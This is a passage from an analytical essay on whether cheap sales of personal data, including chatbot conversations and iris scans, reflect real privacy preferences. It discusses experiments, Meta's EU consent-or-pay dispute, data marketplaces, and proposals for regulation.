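A defender of cheap data deals could accept all these findings and still defend the deals. People demand more to give up a mug than they would pay to buy it, and supermarkets put profitable brands at eye level, but nobody concludes that the sales are void. Lee and Weber's *Online Appendix for Revealed Privacy Preferences* (2023) supports this comparison with a follow-up experiment that replaced exposure to strangers with losses of money. Only 44% of participants were perfectly consistent, so people are apparently no more inconsistent about privacy than about money.

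The objection is sound as a point about consent. A shopper who kept the tracked card knew what it involved and could have swapped it in seconds. Her consent was valid even if she would have chosen differently had she been given the other card first. Most decisions would have gone differently in some other circumstances, so if that invalidated consent, most consent would be invalid.

But the objection does not show that people's choices reveal how much they value their privacy. A supermarket can sell cereal without proving how much its customers value it, but the argument that cheap sales of data make privacy laws unnecessary works only if the price reflects a stable value. Ordinary shoppers can also compare prices and learn from a bad purchase, while someone who sold her chats for too little may never find out. Acquisti and colleagues point out that people usually give up data as part of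 some other transaction, and that much of the later trade in it happens out of their sight.

It also matters whether people still understand their choice after it has been framed for them. Farronato and colleagues found that many people close cookie banners without choosing anything, and that many wrongly believe this rejects tracking, when most American websites treat it as acceptance. A website that counts those visitors as willing is relying on a mistake. The shoppers at the mall made no such mistake, so their consent was better, even though the card they started with strongly influenced them.

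### Meta and the right to start with privacy

The mall experiment randomly selected which shoppers started with the anonymous card. In European online advertising, the law sets the default. When a company needs consent under the GDPR, a user who does nothing keeps her data private, like a shopper who starts with the anonymous card and keeps it. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law for the largest platforms, requires them to get such consent before combining data from different services for advertising.

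Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, responded in November 2023 with an offer known as "consent or pay". Users could accept personalised advertising based on all their data or pay for a version without ads, which cost up to €12.99 a month according to The Current. This put users in the position of the shopper with the tracked card, who has to give up money to get privacy. The mall experiment suggests that far fewer people will pay for privacy than would refuse to sell it if they already had it, even if they care about it equally. A low number of subscribers would therefore be poor evidence that Europeans are content with tracking.

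Meta had a serious defence. Running a social network costs money, and nobody is obviously entitled to use one for free. The EU's Court of Justice said in 2023 that a platform could, if necessary, charge an appropriate fee for an alternative without tracking. Meta cited the court when the European Commission announced preliminary findings against it in July 2024, saying that its subscription "follows the direction of the highest court in Europe" (Fortune, 2024).

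The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, had taken a stricter view in an opinion of 17 April 2024. It concluded that large platforms will in most cases fail to obtain valid consent if they offer users only a choice between paying and accepting behavioural advertising, and it urged them to consider a free alternative that uses less data. The board also said that platforms must tell users about processing "that run[s] in the background and of which they may not be aware". BEUC, a federation of consumer groups that has filed complaints against Meta, quotes this passage in *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026).

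Under Meta's original offer, a user who strongly objected to tracking might still have accepted it to avoid paying €156 a year. If she can also get the same service free with less tracking and less personalized advertising, accepting full tracking is better evidence of how she feels about it. Meta introduced such an option in November 2024, though ad breaks interrupted the users who chose it.

On 23 April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for breaching the DMA because, according to Euronews (2026), the model "did not give users a genuine choice". SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* explains that the decision covers only March to November 2024, when users had just the two original options. The Commission left open whether the later version was lawful. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025)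 announced in December 2025 that Meta would give users a new choice from January 2026 between sharing all their data and sharing less. The paid subscription remains available, according to heise online's *DMA*. The settlement does not apply in Britain, where Meta said in September 2025 that it would offer only payment or full tracking.

The dispute has since moved from the options to how Meta presents them. BEUC examined the new screens and acknowledged one improvement. Meta had removed a page that told users they were "all set" before they reached the choice about less personalised ads. But users still reach that choice only after deciding between paying and seeing ads, and the ad breaks remain. BEUC also thinks Meta carries over each user's earlier setting, so most people probably find full personalisation already selected. In March 2026, BEUC asked the Commission to impose periodic penalties.

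The Commission has said it will gather evidence on how many users choose the new option. If BEUC is right about the preselected setting, a low figure would partly reflect the default. A fairer test would be to start some users with less tracking and count how many switch.

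## Facebook users offered 50 cents who avoided learning what they gave up

People who close a cookie banner often don't know that the website treats this as consent. A clear notice would correct this mistake only if they read it. Svirsky (2022), in *Privacy and Information Avoidance*, tested whether people would look at a privacy notice that was free, instant and two words long. More than half did not look, and many of them gave up data that they would probably have kept if they had seen the notice.

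Information avoidance is choosing not to learn something relevant even though it is free or nearly free to learn. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews evidence that people do this even when the information would be useful to them. One reason is that knowing something can be unpleasant in itself. Svirsky adapted a 2007 experiment by Dana and colleagues, in which participants chose between getting $6 while a stranger got $1 and getting $5 each. Most chose $5 each. But when the experimenters hid the stranger's payoffs and let participants reveal them with a free click, people tended to leave them hidden and take the $6.

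### Two words behind a button

Svirsky recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to answer a short survey that included questions about their income, credit card debt and dieting. Before starting, each worker chose between a 2-cent bonus and a 52-cent bonus. One came with "high privacy", which meant answering anonymously, and the other with "low privacy", which meant logging in with Facebook and sharing their name, profile picture, gender and email address with the researcher.

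One group saw the bonuses and the privacy settings side by side, while another saw only the bonuses. Workers in the second group knew that one of the two options meant low privacy and that each was equally likely to be that one, and they could click a button to find out which. Svirsky left out the half of all cases in which the larger bonus came with high privacy, because they involved no trade-off.

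*Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?* (Svirsky, 2019), a working version of the article, reports that 64% of users refused to log in for the extra 50 cents when they could see what they would give up. When the privacy settings were hidden, only 40% kept their data private, and 58% never clicked to reveal them.

Some of the workers who didn't click had no reason to. Let v be the value in dollars that a worker puts on keeping her profile private. If v is less than $0.50, she will take the larger bonus whatever the hidden column shows. If v is more than that, clicking lets her switch to the smaller bonus in the half of cases where the larger one would cost her privacy. She then keeps something worth v and gives up 50 cents, so on average the click is worth

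½ × (v − $0.50).

For a worker who values her privacy at $5, clicking to learn what she would give up is worth $2.25, or nearly half an hour's pay on Mechanical Turk. When people could see what they were trading, 36% took the money, so roughly the same share of the other group would have taken it anyway and had no use for the click. The remaining people who didn't click, about 22% of that group, passed up information that was worth something to them.

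Most of these people probably valued their privacy at more than a few cents. In Svirsky's 2018 draft, a separate group of 111 workers considered offers from 50 cents to $5. About 31% would sell for 50 cents and 42% refused even $5, while only 7% would have refused 50 cents but accepted $2. Hiding the settings cut refusals by 24 percentage points, more than that 7% could account for, so it must have changed the choices of many people who would have turned down $2 in an open trade.

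To test whether workers were simply avoiding the effort of clicking, Svirsky ran a placebo version in which the hidden column showed a second sum of money instead of a privacy setting. The sums matched the prices people had put on their privacy in an earlier experiment. In this version 66% clicked, compared with 42% when the column concerned privacy, so the button itself can't explain the difference. Confusion can't explain much of it either. Workers who wrongly assumed that the smaller bonus was always the private one would have taken it without clicking, and fewer than 4% did that in the 2018 draft.

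### The reruns during the Cambridge Analytica scandal

Svirsky ran an early round of the experiment on 23 February 2018. About three weeks later, newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from 50 million Facebook profiles, an estimate that later rose to nearly 90 million. The firm had made an offer much like Svirsky's, paying Mechanical Turk workers $2 to $4 to share their Facebook data. It also got their permission, under false pretences, to collect their friends' data. Svirsky repeated the experiment with new participants on 29 March, at the height of the scandal, and again on 9 May.

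In the open trade, the share who refused 50 cents stayed between 63% and 67% in all three rounds. When the settings were hidden, the share who kept their data private rose from 40% before the scandal to 58% at its height, because more people clicked to see them, and then fell to 46%. Svirsky warns that each round had different participants and that something other than the scandal could have caused the changes. If the scandal was the cause, it made people more willing to look without making them value their privacy more. That fits the idea that many already knew they would mind sharing their data and usually preferred not to check.

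Svirsky concludes that better privacy notices will do little good if people avoid even a two-word one. This seems too pessimistic, because the same two words led almost two thirds of people to refuse when the words appeared next to the price. The experiment is strong evidence against notices that people can skip, but it also suggests that short notices work well when people can't avoid seeing them.

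### Whether skipping a notice waives it

A worker who took the 52 cents without clicking had the chance to learn what she was giving up and declined it. Arguably, she waived the information and her consent is as good as anyone's, just as a patient who tells her surgeon to skip the details has still authorised the operation. Philosophers who require only a fair opportunity to understand would accept the worker's consent, because she could have found out by clicking a free button. Economists have often taken a similar view of privacy. Cofone quotes George Stigler, who wrote in 1980 that "in voluntary transactions there is no reason to interfere to protect one party", provided the market is competitive.

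The other answer is that she didn't understand what she agreed to, and that the button doesn't change this. The patient who waves away the details would most likely have agreed to the operation after hearing them, but many of the workers would have refused if they had seen the privacy setting, and some may have left it hidden for that reason. On this view, they avoided the information because it would have forced an uncomfortable choice, not because they had decided it was unimportant, and the design of the page made it easy to take the money without looking.

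People are entitled to avoid information that might make them hesitate, and their choice is still a choice, as when a diner orders cake without looking at the calorie count. Svirsky's workers also knew, without clicking, which data were at stake, who would receive them and that the chance of giving them up was one in two. Because they understood the terms of this gamble, their consent to it was probably valid even on the stricter view, which requires substantial understanding. But their consent is poor evidence of their normative preferences, since so many people chose differently when they could see the settings.

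Most data deals tell people much less about what they could find out. A user can't tell from a link marked "Terms" what she would learn by opening it, and she can hardly waive information without knowing what it is about. Suppose the woman who is offered $5 for her chatbot conversations sees a button marked "Find out whether we will sell your chats to other companies". She knowingly takes a chance on resale if she ignores that button, but not if the same fact is in the fourteenth paragraph of a document she never opens.

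A data buyer that tests both designs and hides the notice because fewer people then refuse is deliberately collecting agreements it expects to lose by being open. The people who sold their data may have consented, but the company can't cite how many agreed as proof that people don't mind. The friends of the workers whom Cambridge Analytica paid weren't even offered a way to learn what was being shared about them.

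### Telling people what their data earn

If ignorance explains why people sell their data cheaply, telling them more should raise their prices. In *Information Frictions and Heterogeneity in Valuations of Personal Data*, Collis, Moehring and colleagues (2021) asked 4,149 American Facebook users for the lowest payment they would accept to hand over everything in their accounts, including photos and private messages. As in Lin and Strulov-Shlain's study, participants faced a random offer, which gave them good reason to answer honestly. The median price was $750, and about a quarter of participants asked for $10,000 or more, which was in effect a refusal. Eighteen people named prices low enough for a sale, and 14 of them uploaded their data.

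Some participants then learned that Facebook expected to earn about $400 from each North American user over the next three years. The rest learned that Facebook users affected by a misuse of their data had each received about $400 in a legal settlement. When the researchers let everyone reconsider, 28.6% changed their price, and 98.2% of those people raised it. Among people who had asked for less than $400, 53% changed their price. In a separate group of 251 people who were invited to reconsider without new information, only 2.3% changed their price, so being asked twice does not by itself explain the changes.

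Some participants seem to have treated $400 as the going rate, since the share asking for exactly that amount rose from 0.9% to 7.3%. Collis and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because people who had asked for more than $400 hardly ever lowered their price. One could reply that learning a market price gives sellers an obvious reason to raise a low price but no reason to lower a high one. Either way, the revenue figure's effect is hard to explain by privacy alone. The figure contained no information about what might happen to participants if they shared their messages, yet 49% of those who had asked for less than $400 changed their price after seeing it, apparently because they cared about how the gains were divided. The settlement had a slightly larger effect, at 55%, and people who read about it were more likely to cite the sensitivity of their data when explaining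 their decision.

People who asked for the least were the most likely to change their price. The median price was $500 for Black participants and $1,000 for white participants, and $558 for women and $1,000 for men. Black participants, women and people on low incomes were more likely than others to change their price, which narrowed the gaps but did not close them. Some people who had already thought about the subject were also unaware of these figures. Collis and colleagues surveyed 652 members of the Data Dividend Project, which campaigns for technology companies to share their data revenue with users, and 29.4% of them changed their price.

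This kind of ignorance is mainly a problem of fairness. The woman with the chatbot can understand exactly what a company will do with her conversations and still not know whether $5 is a reasonable price.

### A known risk and a vague one

People selling their data may also want to know how likely something is to go wrong. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), 610 people used a simulated shopping site. They could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins, or submit three pieces of personal data to an AI system and get a personalised basket worth 35 coins. Fifty coins were worth a dollar. If the data leaked, a seller's pricing algorithm would use it to charge them 30 coins more for a later purchase.

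Some participants knew the chance of a leak was 30%. For them, the personalised basket was worth 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins on average, more than the standard one. Others knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%. Even at 50%, the personalised basket was worth 35 − 0.5 × 30 = 20 coins, so on average they could not lose by choosing it. To separate concern about privacy from dislike of risk, Erlei and colleagues told comparison groups that a random surcharge, not a leak, would cost them the extra 30 coins.

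When the risk of a leak or a surcharge was exactly 30%, about half the participants chose the personalised basket. When the risk was vague, 56% chose it if the danger was a surcharge, 42% if it was a leak of data about their preferences, such as their attitude to risk, and 34% if it was a leak of their age, gender and income. The difference between the two kinds of data could easily be due to chance. The difference between leaks and surcharges is probably real, although it was only just statistically significant for preference data.

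So vagueness and the threat of a leak put people off only when combined. Participants may have assumed the worst about a leak when they had no exact figure. Svirsky's result is compatible with this, because the workers who left the privacy settings hidden knew the odds were exactly one in two. Other experiments suggest otherwise, including one by Sachs and Schnurr, cited by Erlei and colleagues, in which people preferred not to know how likely a privacy violation was when they stood to lose from it.

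A company that buys conversations for AI training can't honestly give a risk figure like 30%, because nobody knows the exact probability that a model will repeat a particular passage or that someone will steal the stored copy. An honest notice would have to be vague, and Erlei's results suggest that the vagueness would scare off some sellers. The buyer therefore has a reason to leave the risk out, or to offer true but irrelevant reassurance of the kind that seemed to make MIT students less careful.

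### Learning that the recipient can profit

*Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* (Joy Wu, 2025) reports the experiment most relevant to resale for AI training. Wu varied whether people knew that the recipient of their data could make money by passing it on. The 1,188 participants, mostly students, answered 50 questions about their attitudes and habits and received scores for five personality traits. They then decided whether to share the scores, along with their names and email addresses, with other people in the study. Each participant considered four offers in random order. For each offer, they could choose the lowest price they would accept, from a list running from 1 cent to $2.99, or refuse altogether. Wu carried out one of each participant's decisions.

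| Who would receive the data | Refused at every listed price |
|---|---|
| One person, with no mention of profit | 21% |
| Thirty people, with no mention of profit | 29% |
| One person who can profit from the data, with no mention of a buyer | 37% |
| One or thirty people who can profit by selling the data to a third party | 39–42% |

*Refusals in Wu's experiment. Some participants saw each of the offers in the last two rows, and everyone saw the offer of one person who can sell.*

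Participants' odds of refusing to share their data were 2.83 times as high when the single recipient could sell it as when nobody had mentioned profit. Those who still agreed asked for about 39 cents more.

Wu concludes that many people dislike others profiting from their data, regardless of who sees the data. They may think it unfair to be left out of the profit, or feel that the data are still theirs. Participants objected more to one recipient who could sell the data than to thirty who would simply see them, so wider exposure doesn't seem to explain the objection to resale. They also refused about as often when one recipient could sell the data as when thirty could. In another version, the buyer was another person from the study, no more threatening than the original recipient, and participants were still more reluctant to share than when thirty people would simply see the data.

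A company may train an AI model on a year of conversations without any employee reading them. It uses them to build a product that it sells, and a data broker may also make money from them. A promise that no human will read the conversations therefore addresses exposure, which mattered less to Wu's participants than profit did.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Participants saw several offers in a row, and the contrast between them probably made resale stand out. If one counts only the first offer each person saw, Wu's estimates imply that refusals rose from about 25% to 34%, and the evidence that resale deterred people is no clearer than the evidence that having thirty recipients did. The first offer is closer to real life, where a seller usually sees only one. Wu also discusses an experiment by Buckman and colleagues in which warning people that a third party might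 receive their data did not change their behaviour. Wu's participants were sharing personality scores with strangers in a university study, where resale was a surprise. People who assume that every company already sells their data might react less.

Even by the smaller estimate, roughly one person in eleven would share her data if she weren't told about resale but refuse if she were. Under the medical standard of disclosure, the buyer should therefore tell her. Letting people click a button to find out about resale would be better than not disclosing it, but after Svirsky's experiment a company could not expect most people to click.

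## Marketplaces where people set a price for their own data

The woman offered $5 for her chatbot conversations could only accept or refuse. On a data marketplace, she would set the price herself, which might help if the problem with cheap data deals is that companies offer insulting prices. She would still have to price something she has never sold and find a buyer willing to pay that much.

### What X users would take for their archives

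X, formerly Twitter, lets users download an archive of their account, including their posts, likes and direct messages. Social scientists want these archives because platforms have made it harder to collect data directly. Some researchers ask users to donate their archives, but few respond, and many of those who start don't finish.

In 2025, Alizadeh and Gilardi ran two experiments with 2,500 American users of X to test whether a marketplace would make people more willing to share their data. They asked users how much money they would accept for their X archive. Willingness to share it was 12 to 25 percentage points higher with a marketplace than with a free donation. About 64% named a price within a suggested range of 25 cents to $2.

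Someone who would sell her archive but not donate it may think that people who gain from her posts should give her something in return. Her choice doesn't necessarily mean that money impaired her judgment, and two dollars is too little to be an undue inducement.

The low prices are harder to interpret. A user who has never sold an archive and sees a range of 25 cents to $2 has a good reason to ask for $1, however much she values her privacy. The median price in Collis and colleagues' study was $750 for everything in a Facebook account. The suggested range probably doesn't explain that whole gap. When Lin and Strulov-Shlain showed people a lower list of prices, valuations fell by about 37%, a large effect but much too small to account for a difference of several hundred times. Facebook accounts may also seem more personal than X accounts, which are often public. People in the Facebook study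 also knew they might really have to upload their data, while participants in the X experiments could say $1 without ever having to send the file.

### An asking price of 60 cents

People may answer carelessly when a question about price is hypothetical. In a real negotiation, they may ask for more than they would accept, so a seller willing to take 60 cents may first ask for $5. In 1964, Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published a method that discourages both problems, and the two Facebook studies used versions of it.

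Suppose an X user would sell her archive for no less than 60 cents. She writes down an asking price, and a computer draws a random offer between 25 cents and $2. If the offer is at least as high as her asking price, she sells for the amount offered, which may be well above what she asked. Otherwise, she keeps her archive.

| Random offer | She asks for 30 cents | She asks for 60 cents | She asks for $1 |
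|---|---|---|---|
| 45 cents | Sells, 15 cents worse off | Keeps the archive | Keeps the archive |
| 80 cents | Sells, 20 cents better off | Sells, 20 cents better off | Keeps the archive, misses a gain of 20 cents |
| $1.50 | Sells, 90 cents better off | Sells, 90 cents better off | Sells, 90 cents better off |

*Outcomes for a user whose true minimum is 60 cents.*

Her asking price determines whether she sells but not how much she receives, so she gains nothing by moving it away from 60 cents.

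The reward for honesty is small, however. Let v be her true minimum and p the price she states. If every offer in the range is equally likely, the chance of an offer falling between p and v is the distance between them divided by $1.75, and such an offer costs her half that distance on average. The expected cost of a wrong answer is therefore

(p − v)² ÷ (2 × $1.75).

Asking for $1 instead of 60 cents costs her less than 5 cents on average, and asking for 30 cents costs her less than 3. Someone in a hurry could sensibly accept that loss and type the first number that came to mind. If the sale is hypothetical, as in the X experiments, a wrong answer costs nothing.

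The method also assumes the seller has a minimum price in mind. If she doesn't, she may choose one from the announced range. In the experiment *Eliciting the Willingness to Sell Data from Multiple Social Networks*, participants can ask up to €30 for each set of data, and the registered plan notes that announcing the range may affect their answers. The experiment is more realistic in another respect, because some participants sell their data to a private company that actually receives it.

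### People who will not name a price

Average asking prices leave out people who refuse to sell. Benndorf and Normann (2018) ran laboratory experiments with real payments and told participants clearly how the data would be used. About one in six refused to sell at any price, and a similar share sold for €2.50 or less. Those willing to sell asked for an average of €15 for their contact details and €19 for their Facebook data.

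Refusal was much more common in *Measuring Lay Reactions to Personal Data Markets*. In every version of the experiment, more than 40% of participants declined to name a price. In three of the four versions, the median price named was about ten times the market price. Offering people a share of the profits did not make them more willing to name a price.

That last result complicates the explanation that people resist selling because they feel cheated. Wu's participants were more reluctant to share data when the recipient could profit from it, and many of Collis's raised their prices after learning what Facebook earned. If unfairness were the only objection, a share of the profits should have persuaded some of the refusers. Perhaps they think people shouldn't sell personal data, or perhaps they find the pricing task too hard and choose the easiest option. Offering more money would not answer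 the objection to selling, and it would only partly help people who find pricing hard.

It isn't clear why refusal was so much rarer in Benndorf and Normann's laboratory. They explained clearly how they would use the data, which may have reassured people. That would fit Erlei's finding that a vague risk of a leak deters people more than a known one. People who volunteer for paid laboratory sessions may also be unusually willing to sell their data.

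People who don't want to sell their data can stay away from a marketplace, but their absence makes its prices a poor guide to what the public thinks its data are worth. Staying away also doesn't keep their data off the market, because a seller's X archive contains the direct messages that other people sent her. The senders have no say when a friend sells those messages for $1, even if they would have refused any price.

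### Verb and its predecessors

Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* describes a marketplace that the American company Verb opened in August 2026, where people can sell their data to AI developers. A user installs a tracker on her phone, which records activity such as shopping and social media use. She can switch off categories she wants to keep private, such as searches, and sets a price for the rest with the help of an estimate from Verb. Any company she hasn't excluded can then buy the data. Verb's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, expects AI labs to be the biggest buyers.

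Verb began as a polling product. Axios' *Gen Z's new side hustle* (2025) reported that in May 2025 the polling company Generation Lab was offering young people $50 or more a month to install the tracker. The company used their data to build a "digital twin" of each person, a simulation that clients could question about news habits or favourite apps. Unlike those users, who could expect a monthly payment, a user of the new marketplace chooses her own price but gets nothing if no company will pay it.

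TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026) reported in October that Verb had about 25,000 users and that Beschloss expected about a million in a year or so. It gave no figures for sales or payments, so outsiders can't tell how much users have earned since the launch or whether AI labs are buying at the prices people set.

The Wired reporter Gregory Barber tried to sell his data through several services and ended up with crypto tokens worth about 0.3 cents, according to IAPP's *selling personal data is not worth much*. Investors are still funding the idea. *Signed data pioneer SignSplit launches with $400M to help everyone get paid* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that SignSplit raised $400 million at a valuation of $1 billion in October. The company attaches a digital signature to people's data to record their consent and the terms of use, and says it will pay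 contributors according to how often AI developers use their data. Wheatley doesn't mention what a typical contributor can expect to earn.

Verb's pricing also differs from the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method in that a seller's asking price affects how much she earns. She therefore has reason to ask for the most a buyer would pay, but she doesn't know that figure, while a large AI lab can compare thousands of sellers. Verb's estimate may be the only guidance she has. If it influences her as the price lists influenced Facebook users, Verb largely sets her price, even though she appears to choose it.

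Verb's design is a better way of getting consent than a single "I agree" button because the user decides which kinds of activity to include, knows that she is selling and can turn away buyers she distrusts. It is weakest at getting consent to how the data will be used. If any company may buy unless she has excluded it, she has to anticipate every buyer she would object to, including ones she has never heard of. Asking her to approve each buyer would solve this but would slow sales.

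Verb also says it excludes passwords, text messages and health data from analysis. This is a safeguard, but it could mislead people, as the true statement about encryption seems to have misled some MIT students. Someone who buys pregnancy tests and searches for clinics reveals a good deal about her health without sharing a medical record.

Axios cites a 2023 survey by the security company Malwarebytes in which 33% of Gen Z agreed that they didn't mind websites or apps tracking them, compared with 22% of older adults. Two thirds of Gen Z therefore did not agree, although companies that buy data often suggest that young people are comfortable selling their data.

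### A deal that benefits both sides

Letting people name a price does not guarantee a fair one. If the woman with the chatbot would accept as little as $2 and the company expects to earn $300 from her record, any price in between leaves both better off.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer wrote about exploitation that benefits both sides, as when a tug captain demands a fortune to tow a sinking ship. He considered a price fair if it was roughly what people would pay in a competitive market, where neither side can use the other's special vulnerability. By that standard, if ten companies are competing for similar conversations and none will offer more than $5, the company doesn't exploit the woman, even if she urgently needs cash.

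Sellers may get little under this standard, because a competitive price depends on how easily buyers can find a substitute, and a year of one person's chats has millions. The price falls further when people's data overlap. If a buyer can already guess most of a woman's habits from data her friends have sold, it has little reason to pay her for the same information.

Matt Zwolinski argues in his defence of price gouging that if a sale benefits both sides, both agree to it and nobody else suffers, it can hardly be worse than not trading at all. A company that buys the woman's chats for $5 has done more for her than one that ignores her, yet people condemn only the buyer. If the law required a minimum of $50, the company might buy nothing, and she would lose the $5 she wanted.

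Zwolinski's argument is a good reason to be careful about banning low payments, but it doesn't show that they are fair. It also depends on the sale harming no one else, a condition that data sales often fail to meet. The woman's chats include her sister's debts, so selling them may expose the sister to harm that refusing would not. Comparing a sale with no sale is also incomplete in an industry where companies can get data without paying. A seller may accept $5 because she expects AI companies to use her words anyway. If they had to ask her permission every time, she might hold out for more.

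### Data as labour

Eric Posner, a legal scholar, and Glen Weyl, an economist, think the low price reflects a lack of bargaining power. In their 2018 book *Radical Markets*, they argue that society treats data as a by-product of using online services, which companies may collect as they like, but should treat it as work. They say that because AI systems learn from what people write and choose, those people contribute to the product and should earn something from it. Posner and Weyl compare the large technology companies to a dominant employer in a town with few other jobs, and suggest that users form unions to bargain with them.

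The usual reply is that one person's data adds almost nothing to a model. Suppose a company trains a model on 100 million people's conversations and earns $1 billion from it, an average of $10 per person. If one woman withdraws her data, the company loses almost nothing, because the model can learn nearly the same things from everyone else's conversations. Her marginal contribution is therefore close to zero, but if everyone withdrew, the company might have no product.

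Both figures are accurate, and they support different prices. A woman bargaining alone can withhold only her marginal contribution, so she will earn next to nothing in a competitive market. A union representing all 100 million people can withhold all the data, so it could demand a large part of the $1 billion. Advocates of data as labour also reply that the value of extra data doesn't always shrink, because a larger collection can let a model perform harder tasks. That may be true of unusual material, such as a specialist's account of how she diagnoses rare diseases, but it is less plausible for another thousand requests to rewrite an email.

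Some companies already combine people's data. SignSplit offers "data pools" of similar material from many contributors, and Vana asks users to pool their data and then decide together which companies may train on it. A pool has more bargaining power than any one member, but a member who joins agrees to accept the group's decisions, and the majority may approve a buyer she would have refused. Her consent can be valid if she knows this in advance and can leave before a sale.

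Regulation, like collective bargaining, could strengthen the seller's position. Bruegel (2026) proposes regulated data markets in which people can use a platform free of charge with more privacy by default, and the platform has to offer them something for additional data. Bruegel would also ban trade in sensitive personal data, which would probably exclude much of what the woman told her chatbot. The private default resembles giving every shopper at the mall the anonymous card to start with, and the experiment there suggests that many people would keep it.

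### California's rule on the value of data

California is one of the few places where the law ties payments for data to the data's value. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, a company may pay people for collecting, keeping or selling their personal information, or charge them a lower price in return for it. The payment or discount must be reasonably related to the value of the data to the business. The company must get people's agreement in advance, let them leave the scheme at any time and avoid incentives that are "unjust, unreasonable, coercive, or usurious". It must also publish a good-faith estimate of the data's value and explain how it calculated the figure.

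The published estimate could make these sales much fairer, since it would give sellers the kind of figure that led many of Collis's participants to raise a low price. If the offer included the estimate, the woman could see whether $5 was most of her data's value or a tiny part of it.

The rule's weakness is that the state's regulations let companies calculate the value of data in several ways, including the marginal value of one consumer's data and the average value across consumers. In the example of the $1 billion model, the marginal value could be almost nothing and the average $10. The rule therefore requires a company to justify its price but doesn't settle the dispute over data as labour.

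The rule also measures value to the business. A record that earns a company $3 could end the woman's marriage if it leaked, and a $3 payment could satisfy the rule without coming close to compensating her for that risk. A well-informed seller may therefore be right to refuse a price that fairly reflects the buyer's gain.

### A ban or a market

A ban on sales of personal data would avoid the difficulty of identifying fair prices. *Privacy for Sale* (Dworczak, Perego and Veldkamp, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare a ban with two alternatives. The model concerns shops that resell records of purchases, so it applies only indirectly to people who sell their own archives. It still shows how a rule about data can change the prices of other goods.

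In the model, a shop with no competitors sells a product to a customer and may then sell the record of the purchase to a third party, such as an advertiser. The customer's benefit is

θ − a × ℓ(θ) − t,

where θ is the most she would pay for the product if her data stayed private, a is how intensively the third party uses her data, ℓ(θ) is how much each unit of that use bothers her, and t is the price. Under what the economists call "data anarchy", the shop can't make a binding promise to keep the record private, so every purchase leads to a sale of data. Under a ban, no records change hands. In a data market, the shop can make an enforceable promise, and may sell a private version of the product alongside a cheaper one that allows it to sell the record.

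An example shows why a ban on selling customers' records can hurt customers. Suppose Ana would pay $10 for a product and Ben would pay $6, and the shop charges both $6 under the ban. Without the ban, the shop sells their records, which bothers Ben as much as losing $1. To keep him, the shop cuts the price to $5, so Ana saves $1 too. If the sale of her data bothers her as much as losing 20 cents, she is 80 cents better off than under the ban. If it bothers her as much as losing $3, she is $2 worse off.

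The result depends on whether the customers who want the product most also mind data use most, a relationship Dworczak and colleagues call the "privacy β". It is positive when keen customers are more sensitive to data use, for instance because companies might use the data to charge them more later. It is negative when keen customers are less sensitive. This could happen if people who can't pay much for the product would also get worse treatment from lenders and insurers who saw their data.

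When the privacy β is negative, a data market leaves nobody worse off than a ban would. When it is positive but small, the market leaves nobody worse off than data anarchy would, but customers disagree about whether it is better than a ban. Those who value the product most tend to prefer the ban, while those who value it less tend to prefer the market, because income from data makes it worthwhile for the shop to serve them. Dworczak and colleagues conclude that a market is a "robust, though imperfect, compromise" and that it tends to help poorer people if willingness to pay rises with income.

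They also offer regulators a test. When the privacy β is positive, a market is at least as good as a ban for everyone only if the private version costs no more than the product would cost under the ban. If it costs more, the shop is charging some customers extra for privacy that a ban would give them at the lower price. Meta's new coding agent, which Axios says costs much less for customers who let the company train on their work, raises the same question, although Meta uses the data itself. Customers can't tell from the two prices alone whether the discount is a payment for data or the full price includes a charge for privacy.

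The case for a market is weaker for archives and conversations than for purchase records. The customer in the model knows how much each use of her data would bother her, but the experiments with gift cards and Facebook data suggest that people's valuations change with how the choice is presented. The model also has only one customer, so it leaves out the possibility that her sale exposes a sister or a friend. And it relies on enforceable promises about where a record goes. A court could order a shop to stop selling receipts, but it would be much harder to reverse the effect of a woman's conversations on an AI model that a buyer had already trained.

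## Payment for iris scans in Brazil and Kenya

Someone who sells a scan of her irises can't change them later, the way she could change what she writes in her chats. Between November 2024 and February 2025, at least 400,000 people in São Paulo let a device scan their irises. They received cryptocurrency worth about 600 reais ($105) in return, according to *I sold my iris; now what?* (Ferreira and do Carmo, 2025). Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, banned the payment but not the scan, because it thought the money could stop people from consenting freely.

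### How World checks that someone is human

The buyer was Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Its project World, formerly Worldcoin, gives people a digital credential called a World ID, which they can use online to prove that they are human. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes the Orb, a sphere that photographs a person's face and irises to confirm she is a unique human before she gets the credential. Software turns her iris pattern into a binary code, and a match with an earlier code would show that she had already registered. Once verified, she could claim free tokens of World's cryptocurrency. The company launched the project in 2023 and hoped to verify a billion people. By April 2026 it had verified nearly 18 million, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки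 ока скорочує працівників* (2026).

The company uses the scans to check people's identities, not to train a chatbot. It told Ferreira and do Carmo, who report for a São Paulo news agency, that it also used them to train systems that tell one person's irises from another's. It planned to sell the technology to others, such as banks and shopping sites. After the article appeared, the company told the agency that it neither sells nor stores personal data. The reporters' account of that reply does not mention training.

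The company also says that the Orb erases its images and that "anonymized data" goes to databases run by trusted third parties, including universities. *MP processa empresa de escaneamento de irís por práticas abusivas* (Gonçalves, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company said it splits the data into fragments, sends them to academic institutions abroad and does not keep them after verification. These statements are hard to reconcile, because World can't recognise someone who comes back for a second ID unless somebody has kept something to compare her with.

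### What the sellers knew

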